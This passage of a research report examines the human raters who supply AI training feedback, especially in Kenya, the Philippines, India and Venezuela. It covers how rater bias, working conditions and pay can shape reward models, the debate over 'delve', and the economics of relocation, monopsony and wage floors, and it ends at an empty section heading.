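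In a second experiment, models wrote test conversations set in each country, played the users and scored the results. On a 10-point scale of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 when the tests mentioned no country and 2.72 when they mentioned one. Gemini 3 Flash did the scoring, so its blind spots affect these numbers. The experiment shows how a developer can add cultural variety to its tests without hiring many people. Filipinos still need to check whether conversations set in the Philippines were scored sensibly, but five were enough for this study.

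### Rewards that a program checks

For some tasks, a developer needs no judge. To train a model to write code, the developer supplies a programming problem and a set of tests. The model writes many solutions, a program runs the tests on each, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that pass. The same method works for math problems whose answers are known in advance, and for formal proofs, because a proof checker can verify every step.

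This removes people from grading individual answers in mathematics and programming, where ordinary raters had little advantage. Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on such problems, partly because few annotators are experts in every branch of mathematics. People still write many of the problems and tests, and must make sure that bad solutions cannot pass.

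The method covers only part of alignment. A program can detect that an AI agent deleted a file it was told to keep, but it can't assess whether a refusal was reasonable or a joke was cruel. Liu and colleagues note that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences. As developers devote more training to tasks with checkable answers, human ratings may make up a smaller share of training but still determine how a model treats people.

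### Specialist contractors

Firms such as Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI recruit programmers, doctors, lawyers and scientists to write difficult problems, sample answers and scoring guides. These specialists have taken over feedback that requires professional knowledge, such as finding the error in a legal argument. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* indicates that the leading developers are paying for this work. No buyer's total 2026 spending on human data appears to be public.

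Job advertisements are a poor substitute for developers' own figures on how much human feedback they use, because a platform may post thousands of vacancies just to build up a reserve of applicants. Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 advertisements between mid-March and mid-July 2025 from Mindrift, a platform that offers to pay people for their expertise. The advertisements omitted that work was not guaranteed, and many people who joined waited weeks or months for a task.

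Much of the data work in richer countries is neither specialized nor well paid. The Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The survey is small and comes from a union trying to organize these workers, so its averages may not hold for the whole country.

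Still, $15 an hour is more than ten times what Sama's minimum salary in Kenya works out to per hour. Buyers would not pay that unless they wanted something they thought they couldn't get in Nairobi, perhaps familiarity with American life or tighter control over confidential material. Kenya's low wages don't attract buyers much for those tasks, and Kenyan raters would have little leverage over them by withholding their work.

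Where specialist work goes depends on more than professional skill. The Kenyans who rented European and Canadian accounts on Outlier mostly offered mathematics and science. If their work was good enough for account holders to keep half the pay, Kenya has some of the expertise that platforms buy in richer countries. India has far more engineers and doctors than Kenya. A host country could try to win this work, but it would compete with every other country that has universities.

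### The loss of tasks in Venezuela

Demand for simple tasks can fall quickly, as it has for Venezuelan workers. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* (2025) describes workers who had labeled images for self-driving cars and warehouse robots, moderated violent content and written articles for search engines. Workers and researchers told the outlet that generative AI had made such jobs scarce and badly paid. In *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025), a repost of the story, Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five platforms from Colombia, says there have been fewer tasks every year. She can wait days, weeks or even months for one.

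The link to AI is plausible for written articles, which a chatbot can now produce in seconds, but less certain for images. Workers can see that their task list is empty, but not whether a model did the tasks, the client canceled the project, or the platform sent the work to another country. Rest of World's account does not count how many tasks were lost to each cause.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela the hidden workforce behind oil ai and a fragile nation* also describes companies cutting back on simple tasks as AI gets better at producing its own training data, and moving toward specialized evaluation. The exact cause hardly matters for Venezuela's bargaining power, because its workers had no way to stop the work from disappearing even though they once made up three quarters of the workforce on two platforms.

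### What a host country still supplies

People still do a lot of safety work. Anthropic pays crowd workers to evaluate safety and attack its models. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of the people who design such tasks, finds that they decide case by case when and how to warn workers about disturbing material. Someone has to read new kinds of abuse before a developer can write a rule about them or train a model to spot them. But much of this material is in English or another language spoken in many countries, so a developer can look for readers in any of them.

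Image and video annotation still needs many workers. The Indian firm Objectways receives far more household video than its staff can label, so a sudden stoppage there would hurt its clients. It would delay robots that need to recognize objects such as plates, but it would have little effect on how chatbots answer questions about suicide.

Feedback in local languages is the best candidate for human work that is hard to replace. Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that a shortage of qualified people now limits what anyone can know about models in many languages. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is fluent, safe and culturally appropriate takes much more than being able to read it. Marivate counts 2,144 African languages, of which 64 appear in one major benchmark for language models. GPT-4o, by now an old model, averaged only 59% on that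 benchmark.

A model cannot easily fill this gap, because the developer would need a competent speaker to check the model's judgments. Kikuyu speakers live mostly in Kenya, so a developer that wanted to know how its chatbot handles a threat written in Kikuyu would probably hire Kenyans.

The developer can also leave Kikuyu untested, which weakens this position. The small number of languages in the benchmark suggests that this is the normal outcome. Scarce speakers have bargaining power only if the developer wants their market or a law requires it to test their language. India has the best prospects on both counts because of its huge number of users. The Philippines has some of the same advantage. Venezuela has almost none because developers can find Spanish speakers in about twenty other countries, although they would still need Venezuelans to judge local slang and politics.

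On the first test, developers still depend on human feedback, but they depend on people in a particular host country only for the narrow task of judging how models behave in that country's languages and culture. This task matters for alignment because a model can classify insults or dangerous requests correctly for one country but wrongly for another. It employs few people, though, and most data workers in these countries do jobs that buyers can move elsewhere or give to a model. Anthropic could make this estimate much firmer by publishing how many of its 50,000 raters work in each country and which tasks they do.

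## Experiments on whether raters and their working conditions change a model

Better pay, more time or safer work for data workers in Kenya or the Philippines would change a model only if the workers' ratings shifted in a consistent direction and the shift survived training.

### How a shared bias can reverse a preference

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that Skywork used to predict its annotators' choices:

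P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's reward

The right-hand side is the logistic function. When d is 0, a rater is equally likely to choose either answer. The probability of choosing A rises toward 100% as A gets better. The developer sees only the choices, so training adjusts the rewards until the formula's probabilities match how often raters chose each answer.

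Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B, with a true reward 0.2 higher, so raters should choose A 55% of the time. Suppose also that A takes careful reading to appreciate, and that raters who are tired, or who fear a penalty for working slowly, judge it as if its reward were 0.5 lower. The difference becomes −0.3, and A's share falls to 43%. The reward model learns that B is better, and training pushes the language model toward answers like B. If fatigue or fear affects only half the raters, A's average share is about 49%, so the reward model still slightly favors B. In this example, raters choose B more often than A once about 40% of them are affected.

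Hiring more raters would not help, because a larger sample averages out random errors but not a bias that many raters share. The reversal occurs only when the two answers are close in quality. With a true difference of 1, the same fatigue lowers A's share from 73% to 62%, and the reward model still ranks A first. Working conditions should therefore matter most where two answers are nearly equal in quality, and hardly at all where one is plainly bad.

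### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Raters differ. In DICES, a 2023 dataset, their disagreement counts as information about a chatbot's safety rather than as error, and the feedback in PRISM (2024) was collected with cultural differences in mind. Such differences could still disappear in training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training separate models on different groups' ratings.

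The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender, on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers also included country in their analysis, but the significant effects they list are for gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

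They then trained seven models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group. In separate runs, they varied the rating scale and how they handled disagreement among raters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the results.

| What the researchers varied | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
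| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 3.5 points |
| Five-point or yes/no scale | Toxicity | 4.4 points |
| Keeping all ratings or using a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 points |

The choice of raters changed the models modestly. In each comparison, the group that judged the original answers more leniently produced the model with the worse score, perhaps because lenient ratings give a model less to correct. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may also be closer to some groups' standards than to others'.

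The largest difference came from how the ratings were combined, which a developer decides after the raters have finished. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for a majority vote and 3.9 for using only answers on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so requiring agreement discarded most of the data, and part of the gap may reflect the amount of training material. Even so, majority voting made more than twice as much difference to toxicity as the raters' gender. Hosting the raters does not in itself give a country influence over how their ratings are combined.

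Reward models can also pass on cultural strengths and weaknesses to the models they train. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same starting model separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that more accurately picked culturally appropriate answers in ten languages produced models that scored higher on separate cultural tests, and this accuracy explained over 60% of the variation in those scores. But most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of a culture, than on the substance of an answer. The experiment compared finished reward models, so it does not show whether different raters would have improved them.

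Training meant to adapt a model to one country can also fail to make it represent that country's people better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models represented various populations before and after "cultural fine-tuning", which is extra training meant to adapt a model to a culture. German fine-tuning improved the match with Germans in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and Mexican fine-tuning did no better for Mexicans. On average, the match got slightly worse in both countries. Cultural fine-tuning need not use preference ratings, so these results are a reason for caution about country-specific training in general, but they don't test what Filipino or Kenyan raters would contribute.

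Larger samples have not filled the gap. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) included 23,404 people and 28 models, but every participant was in the United Kingdom or the United States. The 12-country *CuBEs* study included India and the Philippines, but it compared people's answers rather than models trained on them.

### Pay, time and attention

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers paid two groups of raters differently, trained a model on each group's ratings and compared the models. There is evidence on parts of the chain from pay to ratings to model.

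*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotation, reports that strict limits on viewing time reduce performance and that long sessions without breaks make labels more variable. Uniform piece rates work badly when some items are harder than others, and the review recommends hourly rates based on how long the work really takes. Variable labels harm a model less than biased ones because some of the errors cancel out.

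In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that a model had suggested. Those who spent the most time were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also changed more labels that were already correct. Careful people may work more slowly, so the result doesn't show that giving everyone more time would have the same effect.

Preference raters often stop reading before the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on screen so that 300 participants had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Each participant compared ten pairs of chatbot answers. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. Such a reader could easily miss a dangerous instruction or a factual error in the last paragraph.

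Agreement among the raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But raters who disagreed had read as large a share of the text as those who agreed, and slightly more slowly, so hesitation over a hard choice may explain the disagreement better than carelessness does. Participants received a flat $3 for the tutorial and all ten comparisons, which rewards speed much as piece rates do. The researchers did not test an hourly rate, so they can't say how much of the skipping the flat payment caused.

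Good pay does not guarantee attention either. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) paid 400 recruits, most of them in Africa, an average of $15 an hour to compare pairs of scientific abstracts. That is far more than the surveyed Kenyan data workers earn. The researchers still had to exclude 158 people for failing hidden attention checks. Permanent staff at the same wage might do better, since one-off participants in an online study have no job to lose and no experience to build on.

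Buyers who want to pay for quality need a way to recognize it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference ratings have no correct answer to check against, and that raters legitimately differ. One solution is to hide questions with an obvious answer among the real ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gave each annotator nine comparisons, including two check questions that a reward model could answer with over 99.99% certainty. Such questions catch people who click at random, but they don't show whether someone has thought carefully about a question on which reasonable people differ. A shared bias is most likely to reverse the ratings on questions of that kind.

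Instructions and tools have a clearer effect. Skywork's reward model improved far more from the same annotators' work once they had written criteria, search engines and AI assistants. This is the closest available result to a direct test of working conditions, because it measures how a change in the way people worked affected a reward model. It does not show whether higher wages would have changed the result further.

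### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress biases ratings. They use "rater state" to mean a person's mood, attention and emotional control while working, as opposed to lasting traits such as nationality. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice. They offer a mathematical model and a plan for an audit, but have not shown that the effect exists, and they describe the values in their examples as "plausible but unvalidated".

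In their model, a fraction f of ratings comes from people under strain, and strain changes the chance of choosing a comforting answer by δ, so the average across all ratings moves by f × δ. If strain affects 20% of ratings and adds 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, such as from 50% to 53%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 53% chance of being chosen corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.12 for the comforting answer.

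Training can enlarge that advantage by an amount that depends on λ, the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, a reward advantage of Δr multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(Δr/λ). An advantage of 0.12 then turns even odds into about 1.13 to 1 when λ is 1, and about 3.3 to 1 when λ is 0.1. Real training departs from this ideal, and later stages may undo the change.

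Shared workplaces make the problem harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' judgments is 0.1. Together they provide about as much statistical information as 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent raters. The correlation makes the average less certain without increasing the average bias. It also undermines the usual quality check, which looks for raters who disagree with their colleagues, because the members of an exhausted office may still agree closely with one another.

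The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways strain could also affect preference raters. Workers may move between moderating and rating, or the conversations they rate may concern suicide or abuse. It is unknown how often either happens or whether it changes raters' choices.

The proposed audit examines models from the outside:

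1. The auditor collects 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline safety cases such as hints of suicidal thoughts.
2. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, once with a fixed set of background instructions and once without.
3. Software classifies the sentences in each answer as validating the user's feelings, asking a question or redirecting the user to advice or help. It also records how early the first validation comes.
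4. The auditor checks a fifth of the answers by other methods and compares the scores across models and groups of prompts.

One of the scores is (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of validating sentences and R the number of redirecting ones. An answer with three comforting sentences and one sentence suggesting a helpline would score 2. If the hypothesis is right, affected models should score high on questions about grief and loneliness but behave normally when someone asks for a fact. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that its developer had simply trained to be warm should be warmer everywhere.

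That comparison is the audit's weak point, because a company could deliberately train a model to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions dryly, which would produce the same pattern. The planned pilot can't resolve this either, because it compares three stages of one open model, Tulu 3, whose new preference ratings came from GPT-4o instead of people. The pilot can show whether the measurements work, and perhaps whether a model acting as judge passes on its own emotional style.

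To test the cause, researchers would need to know who gave each rating, when, and after what other work. They could then check whether a person's choices drift during a shift or after a week of violent material, accounting for changes in the prompts and instructions. Buyers and their suppliers hold those records. An experiment would give clearer evidence if the same people rated the same kinds of answers under normal and stressful conditions, but exposing them to more stress raises ethical problems.

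### Guessing what the client wants

The studies of demographic groups asked people for their own opinions, but data workers usually have a different job. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* found that nearly all the annotators and managers asked to define quality described it as some version of doing what the client expects. Annotators settled doubts by asking their superiors.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers. They conclude that workers in insecure jobs often comply rather than give their honest judgment, to avoid losing money. They also describe a shift toward having people check a model's labels, and note that workers tend to confirm any label that looks plausible. A Kenyan rater who does this adds little of a Kenyan point of view to the data.

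Many annotators in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* called the labels self-evident, and the client's categories mostly matched what they saw, which suggests that they weren't constantly suppressing their opinions. But those interviews concerned images, and a client and a worker can agree more easily on whether an image shows a truck than on whether a comment is an insult.

Some developers want raters to comply with their instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes several roles for raters, including "extension", in which they apply the designers' judgment to more examples than the designers could handle themselves. Its main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". A rater hired for this purpose who follows personal values is making a mistake, which the buyer's checks are meant to remove. Replacing Kenyan raters with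 Canadians would then change little, but adding one sentence to the instructions could alter thousands of ratings.

Workers may have more to contribute than this arrangement collects. For *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked annotators to consider how their social position affected their judgments of fairness. Some revised their ratings, and one noticed that a text might discriminate against people who weren't native speakers. Others found the exercise tiring or intrusive and did less. For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Cruxên and colleagues held workshops where journalists and activists discussed how to annotate news about violence against women. Even that group had to settle on what the researchers call a "tactical consensus". These methods bring out knowledge that rushed workers would keep to themselves, but they are slow, and a buyer that wants its own preferences copied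 has no reason to pay for them.

### Did African raters teach chatbots to "delve"?

The best-known claim that raters' nationality changed a model is about ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", which became a joke in 2024. According to Willison's (2024) summary, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that the cause was AI companies outsourcing feedback to countries such as Nigeria, whose formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. Nigerian raters may have rewarded answers that sounded right to them. Despite its fame, "delve" came only thirty-sixth in one 2024 ranking of words typical of AI, according to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026).

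Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for 21 overused words in collections of English from different countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety of English, though most collections held only about a million words, a small sample for counting rare words. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Overall, the participants showed no significant preference. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, they tended to choose the other abstract, possibly because they already associated the word with AI.

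Their 2025 study gives better evidence that feedback in general affects vocabulary. Meta publishes its Llama models both before and after the later stages of training, which include learning from preferences. When continuing medical abstracts, one model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words before those stages and 51 times after them. Participants then compared pairs of abstracts in which one contained more of the words that had become more common. They picked that abstract 52.4% of the time.

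This preference is very slight, equivalent to a reward difference of about 0.1, and it may not be real. The 52.4% is statistically significant if all 4,039 ratings are treated as independent, but the same people rated many pairs. The researchers' second analysis, which allows for this, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is still quite possible. They had also removed "delve" and other notorious words from the texts. Nearly all the participants were African and the rest were Southeast Asian, so it is unknown whether Americans would have chosen differently.

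Training can magnify a trait that raters favor. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models trained on people's preferences wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer, and people gave longer conversations higher ratings. But raters in many places favor length. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may also treat certain words as a sign of quality, in which case the task would explain the overuse of those words, not the raters' dialect. The raters' age could also explain it, since they tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common.

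*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) treats Scale AI's closure of its Remotasks platform in Nigeria, between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, as a natural experiment in labor supply. Chooi measured how closely each model's word pairs matched samples of Nigerian and American English, before and after the later training. At first, the two models were about equally close to each variety. The training then moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also came to use "it is" more often than "it's", as formal Nigerian writing does.

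The result fits the theory but has other explanations. Chooi thinks Meta very likely used Scale AI's workers, but does not show which Nigerians, if any, rated Llama 2. Meta also changed other parts of its training between the two releases. The Nigerian sample was written English, while the word pairs most typical of the American sample included "do you" and "I was", which suggests that it contained more conversation. The differences Chooi measured may therefore be due as much to formality as to nationality.

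The evidence on "delve" itself is mixed. Word pairs containing it were four times as common in the Nigerian sample as in the American one. Its use rose eightfold during Llama 2's later training and sixfold during Llama 3.1's. But the finished Llama 3.1, which should have had no Nigerian raters from Remotasks, used it more often than the finished Llama 2. Chance could explain that difference, since one model's output contained only 12 such pairs and the other's seven. The popular claim is possible but unproven, and there is much stronger evidence that feedback affects style than that African English does.

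### Labor changes that could reach a model

Paid reading time is the most promising change a host country could require, especially if buyers also supply clear criteria and search tools. A rule that replaced piece rates with hourly pay or capped quotas would remove a reason to skip the end of an answer. It might also have kept some of the Brazilian fact-checkers, who had 90 seconds per item, from using ChatGPT to make their judgments. The gain would mostly be in accuracy, because raters would catch more errors and hidden dangers but still apply the buyer's definition of harm.

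Workers' own values could reach a model only if workers could disagree with the instructions without losing pay and the buyer used their answers. A host country can more easily stop an outsourcing firm from punishing workers for dissenting labels than stop a buyer from deleting those labels. Majority voting alone could remove many of the dissenting labels that such a protection had allowed.

Shorter shifts, counseling and the separation of traumatic moderation from preference rating would change models only if something like the rater state hypothesis is true, but workers have good reason to want these protections anyway. An outsourcing firm that introduced them could test the hypothesis cheaply by giving the same team similar pairs of answers before and after the change and comparing the team's choices.

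Raising raters' pay without changing their quotas, instructions or penalties is the change least likely to alter a model. It could still help indirectly if experienced raters stayed longer and judged better, but testing this would require comparing ratings from the same office before and after the raise.

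## Economic models and pay data on what happens when a host country raises costs

A rule that gives raters more pay or more paid reading time makes their work more expensive, and a buyer may move the work elsewhere. How much a country can raise the buyer's costs before the buyer leaves depends on what the buyer would pay in the next-best place and the cost of moving there.

### The relocation condition

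A buyer that cares only about cost stays as long as:

current hourly cost + increase < hourly cost in the best alternative country + (moving cost / hours of work)

The hourly cost is everything the buyer pays for an hour of work, including the intermediary's overheads and profit. The moving cost covers finding a new supplier, training its workers, and any delays and errors during the changeover.

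Suppose an hour of work costs $2.00 in the host country and $2.80 in the best alternative. Moving would cost the buyer $500,000. Spread over the million hours of work the buyer still needs, that adds 50 cents an hour and brings the alternative to $3.30. The host country can therefore raise the hourly cost by up to $1.30 before the buyer would save money by moving.

A $500,000 moving cost adds $5 an hour to the margin when spread over 100,000 hours, but only 5 cents over ten million hours. A host country therefore has the most room to raise costs when a project is small or nearly finished, although a larger workforce also costs more to replace. A buyer that already has trained teams in both countries may pay almost nothing to move, which cuts the margin to 80 cents an hour.

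The host country could use its room to raise costs for more rater time instead of higher pay. If raters spent 65% longer on each comparison at the same hourly wage, a comparison that used to cost $2.00 would cost $3.30. More reading time is more likely than a raise to change a model, but a raise that used up the whole $1.30 would leave no money for extra time.

The amount a host can add to hourly costs before moving the work becomes cheaper also depends on quality. If workers in the alternative country produced 10% less usable work per hour, replacing one host-country hour would cost $2.80 / 0.9, or $3.11, plus the 50 cents for moving, so the host could add $1.61. If they produced 10% more, it could add only about $1.05. Slower, more careful rating might partly offset its added cost in this way, but only if the buyer can tell that the ratings have improved.

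When few people outside the host country speak a language, a developer may have no cheap alternative to hiring there. A developer that wanted Kikuyu ratings from outside Kenya, for example, might have to hire emigrants at American wages. Kenya could then raise the cost of ratings up to what they were worth to the developer. If an hour of ratings was worth $6, Kenya could add almost $4 before the developer stopped testing Kikuyu.

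Countries could also raise costs together. If the alternative country raised its cost by $1, to $3.80, the host's margin would grow from $1.30 to $2.30. But if a third country offered the same work at $3.00, the margin would grow only to $1.50. The cheapest capable country outside the agreement limits how high a joint wage floor can go, and outsourcing firms already operate in dozens of countries in Africa alone.

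### How far apart wages are

These figures are invented, but reported wages give some idea of the real gaps. The table converts those wages to hourly pay, assuming a 40-hour week where the source gives a monthly salary. Many people work longer weeks, so their true hourly pay is lower than the table shows.

| Country | Work | Approximate hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Sama, lowest salary, 2025 | $1.37 |
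| Philippines | Appen's site in Cavite, average | $1.60 |
| India | Objectways, office staff | $1.21 to $1.50 |
| Venezuela | Remotasks, average, 2022 | $0.90 |
| Mexico | Remotasks, advertised pay, undated | $3.13 |

The wage figures for Kenya, India and the Philippines are within about 40 cents of one another. Buyers also pay overheads, which may differ more than wages do. But if overheads are similar, a raise of well under a dollar could make any of the three countries more expensive than the other two, and buyers would then stay only because of the cost of moving or the quality of the work.

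The Mexican figure, more than three times the Venezuelan average, comes from a job advertisement for Remotasks in which Scale AI offered $125 for a 40-hour week. The two figures do not describe the same job, since Scale AI asked for advanced English in the advertisement and the figures may be years apart. Still, the gap suggests that Scale AI had reasons other than price for choosing a country.

Buyers of other remote work also tolerate large pay gaps between countries. In *The International Price of Remote Work*, Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021) found that a worker's country accounted for almost a third of the variation in wages on a large job platform. Workers in richer countries earned more, and differences in occupation and observable characteristics did not explain the gap. If buyers always moved to the cheapest equivalent worker, such gaps should shrink. However, the study also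 found that remote wages respond strongly to changes in the wages of foreign competitors. This favors joint action, because a raise in one country makes it easier for workers elsewhere to ask for more.

### Buyer power and wage floors

The relocation condition takes the current wage as given. If that wage is far below the value of the work, a wage floor could reduce the buyer's profit instead of the number of jobs. Economists call an employer's power to hold wages down monopsony. An employer can have this power even when it has competitors, as long as few workers leave when it pays a little less and few join when it pays a little more.

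The elasticity of labor supply, e, is the percentage by which the labor offered to one employer grows when that employer raises pay by 1%. If e is 0.5, the employer has to pay 2% more to get 1% more labor.

Take a buyer with 100 workers who earn $2 an hour and each produce $6 of value. To attract one more, it has to offer $2.04, and it has to pay everyone the new rate. The extra worker costs $2.04 plus 4 cents for each of the other 100, or $6.04 in total. That is slightly more than the $6 the worker would produce, so the buyer stops at 100. In general:

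wage = e / (1 + e) × value produced

With an elasticity of 0.5, workers receive a third of the value they produce, so a worker who produces $6 is paid $2. If the government sets a wage floor of $3, the buyer can no longer hold wages down by hiring fewer people, because an additional worker costs $3 like everyone else and still produces $6. The higher wage also attracts about 22% more labor. Pay and employment can both rise as long as the floor stays below $6.

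That result holds only if the buyer can't get the work done elsewhere. If wages were its only cost, the buyer in the earlier example would leave once the wage floor passed $3.30, even though the work would still be profitable at $5.

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) estimated the elasticity of labor supply on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks. It reanalyzed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In one, 1,800 workers who had asked to hear about future work were each offered either 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify a product review. Of the 600 people in each group, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Raising pay by two thirds, from 3 to 5 cents, increased the number who accepted by only 4%.

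Across the five experiments, the average elasticity was 0.14. The researchers also tracked nearly 645,000 batches of tasks and found that workers took up better-paid ones only slightly faster, which implied an elasticity of 0.08.

At 0.14, the formula implies that workers receive about 12% of the value they produce. Dube and colleagues' fuller model, which separates attracting workers from keeping them, puts the share below 20%. Neither figure is based on a direct measure of productivity, and both assume that buyers use all their power. The researchers suggest that this power comes from workers' different tastes in tasks and their difficulty comparing them, rather than from a shortage of employers. The site did not let workers sort tasks by real hourly pay.

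The result extends beyond tasks worth a few cents. *Market power and artificial intelligence work on online labour markets* (Duch-Brown, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues, 2021) found elasticities between 0.06 and 0.15 on PeoplePerHour, a European platform where clients hire designers, web developers and other freelancers. Workers there can bargain over pay, which workers on Mechanical Turk could not do.

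The Mechanical Turk result probably carries over less well to outsourcing firms. Someone choosing between a data-labeling office and a call center in Nairobi will compare monthly salaries more carefully than a Mechanical Turk worker compares 3 cents with 5. Duch-Brown and colleagues cite an elasticity estimate of 5.8 for employers on CareerBuilder, a conventional job site. At that elasticity, a worker who produces $6 of value earns $5.12, so there is much less profit for a wage floor to redistribute. There appears to be no published estimate for outsourcing firms in Kenya, India or the Philippines.

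An outsourcing firm also doesn't keep the full value of its employees' work. If a buyer pays the firm $2.80 an hour for work worth $6 to the buyer, a $3 wage floor makes the firm lose money on every hour until it negotiates a higher price. A firm that gets almost half its revenue from one client has little bargaining power to do that.

In *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, Horton (2017) tested minimum wages in an experiment on about 160,000 job openings in a large online labor market. Three quarters of the openings had no minimum wage, and the rest had a randomly assigned minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. The website told applicants who bid below the minimum to raise their bids.

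The administrative jobs, such as data entry and web research, are the closest to data work. In these jobs, a $3 minimum wage raised the pay of the people hired by about 25% and barely changed the chance that an employer hired anyone, but hours worked fell by about a fifth. Around half of that fall happened because employers chose workers with better records, who could finish faster.

The simple monopsony model predicts more work under a moderate wage floor, so the fall in hours in Horton's experiment counts against it. The experiment also gives little support to fears that employers would quickly leave, since those who faced the $4 minimum were no more likely than others to post their jobs on a rival platform with a lower minimum. Employers could avoid a national wage floor more easily, however. The experiment's minimum applied to every applicant for a given job, wherever they lived, but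 an employer facing a Kenyan floor could choose a cheaper applicant from another country on the same platform.

After the experiment, the platform introduced a minimum wage for all hourly jobs. Workers who had charged less raised their bids, and employers hired them much less often. In the published version of the study, Horton (2025) also reports a large drop in the number of posted jobs that the minimum would have affected. A minimum wage might give developers more skilled raters while shutting out the newcomers and low-paid workers it was meant to help.

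### More workers than jobs

In *The global gig economy*, Graham and Anwar are much more pessimistic about workers' bargaining power. They argue that platforms have created a "planetary labour market" with far more people than jobs. As of one day in October 2018, fewer than 7% of the people registered on the freelancing platform Upwork had ever earned at least a dollar there. In the Philippines, 18,869 out of 164,757 had, or about 11%. Irwin similarly reports for the science news site SciDev.Net that 220,000 Filipinos had offered their services on a large platform and 33,000 had ever received work.

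Graham and Anwar also interviewed 65 platform workers in five African countries. Some in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria had earned a dollar an hour or less, and workers generally believed that local regulators could do little about foreign clients. Clients can change where their work is done "for almost zero cost", which would remove the 50 cents an hour for moving from the relocation condition. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) also describes competition across borders driving down data workers' pay.

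Oversupply and monopsony both explain low wages, but they have opposite implications for a wage floor. If thousands of equally good workers are waiting to start at $2, a buyer can hire more of them without raising pay, so it has no reason to limit hiring. A wage floor then creates no jobs, and the buyer can hire workers waiting in another country instead.

The disagreement is over whether people without work could replace those who have it. Registration counts can't settle this, because Graham and Anwar warn that many people may create profiles without intending to look for jobs, while platforms have at times restricted sign-ups from some countries. Their interviews suggest that clients avoid newcomers without ratings, so a new applicant may be unable to replace an experienced worker with the same skills. On Mechanical Turk, about 40% of the people who had asked to hear about future tasks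 did not accept the one they were offered, at any of the three prices, so the number of registered workers can overstate how many would take a particular job.

Workers may pass tasks on to someone cheaper even where a minimum wage applies. The Oxford Internet Institute points out that minimum wages mean less when a worker with a good rating can outsource a task for a fraction of the fee. The rented accounts that AlgorithmWatch investigated already work this way. If the Philippines set a $4 minimum wage for platform work, people in countries without a minimum would have a reason to rent Filipino accounts. The platform's records would show that it had paid the legal wage, though most of the money might never reach the person doing the work.

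### Remotasks Plus in Venezuela

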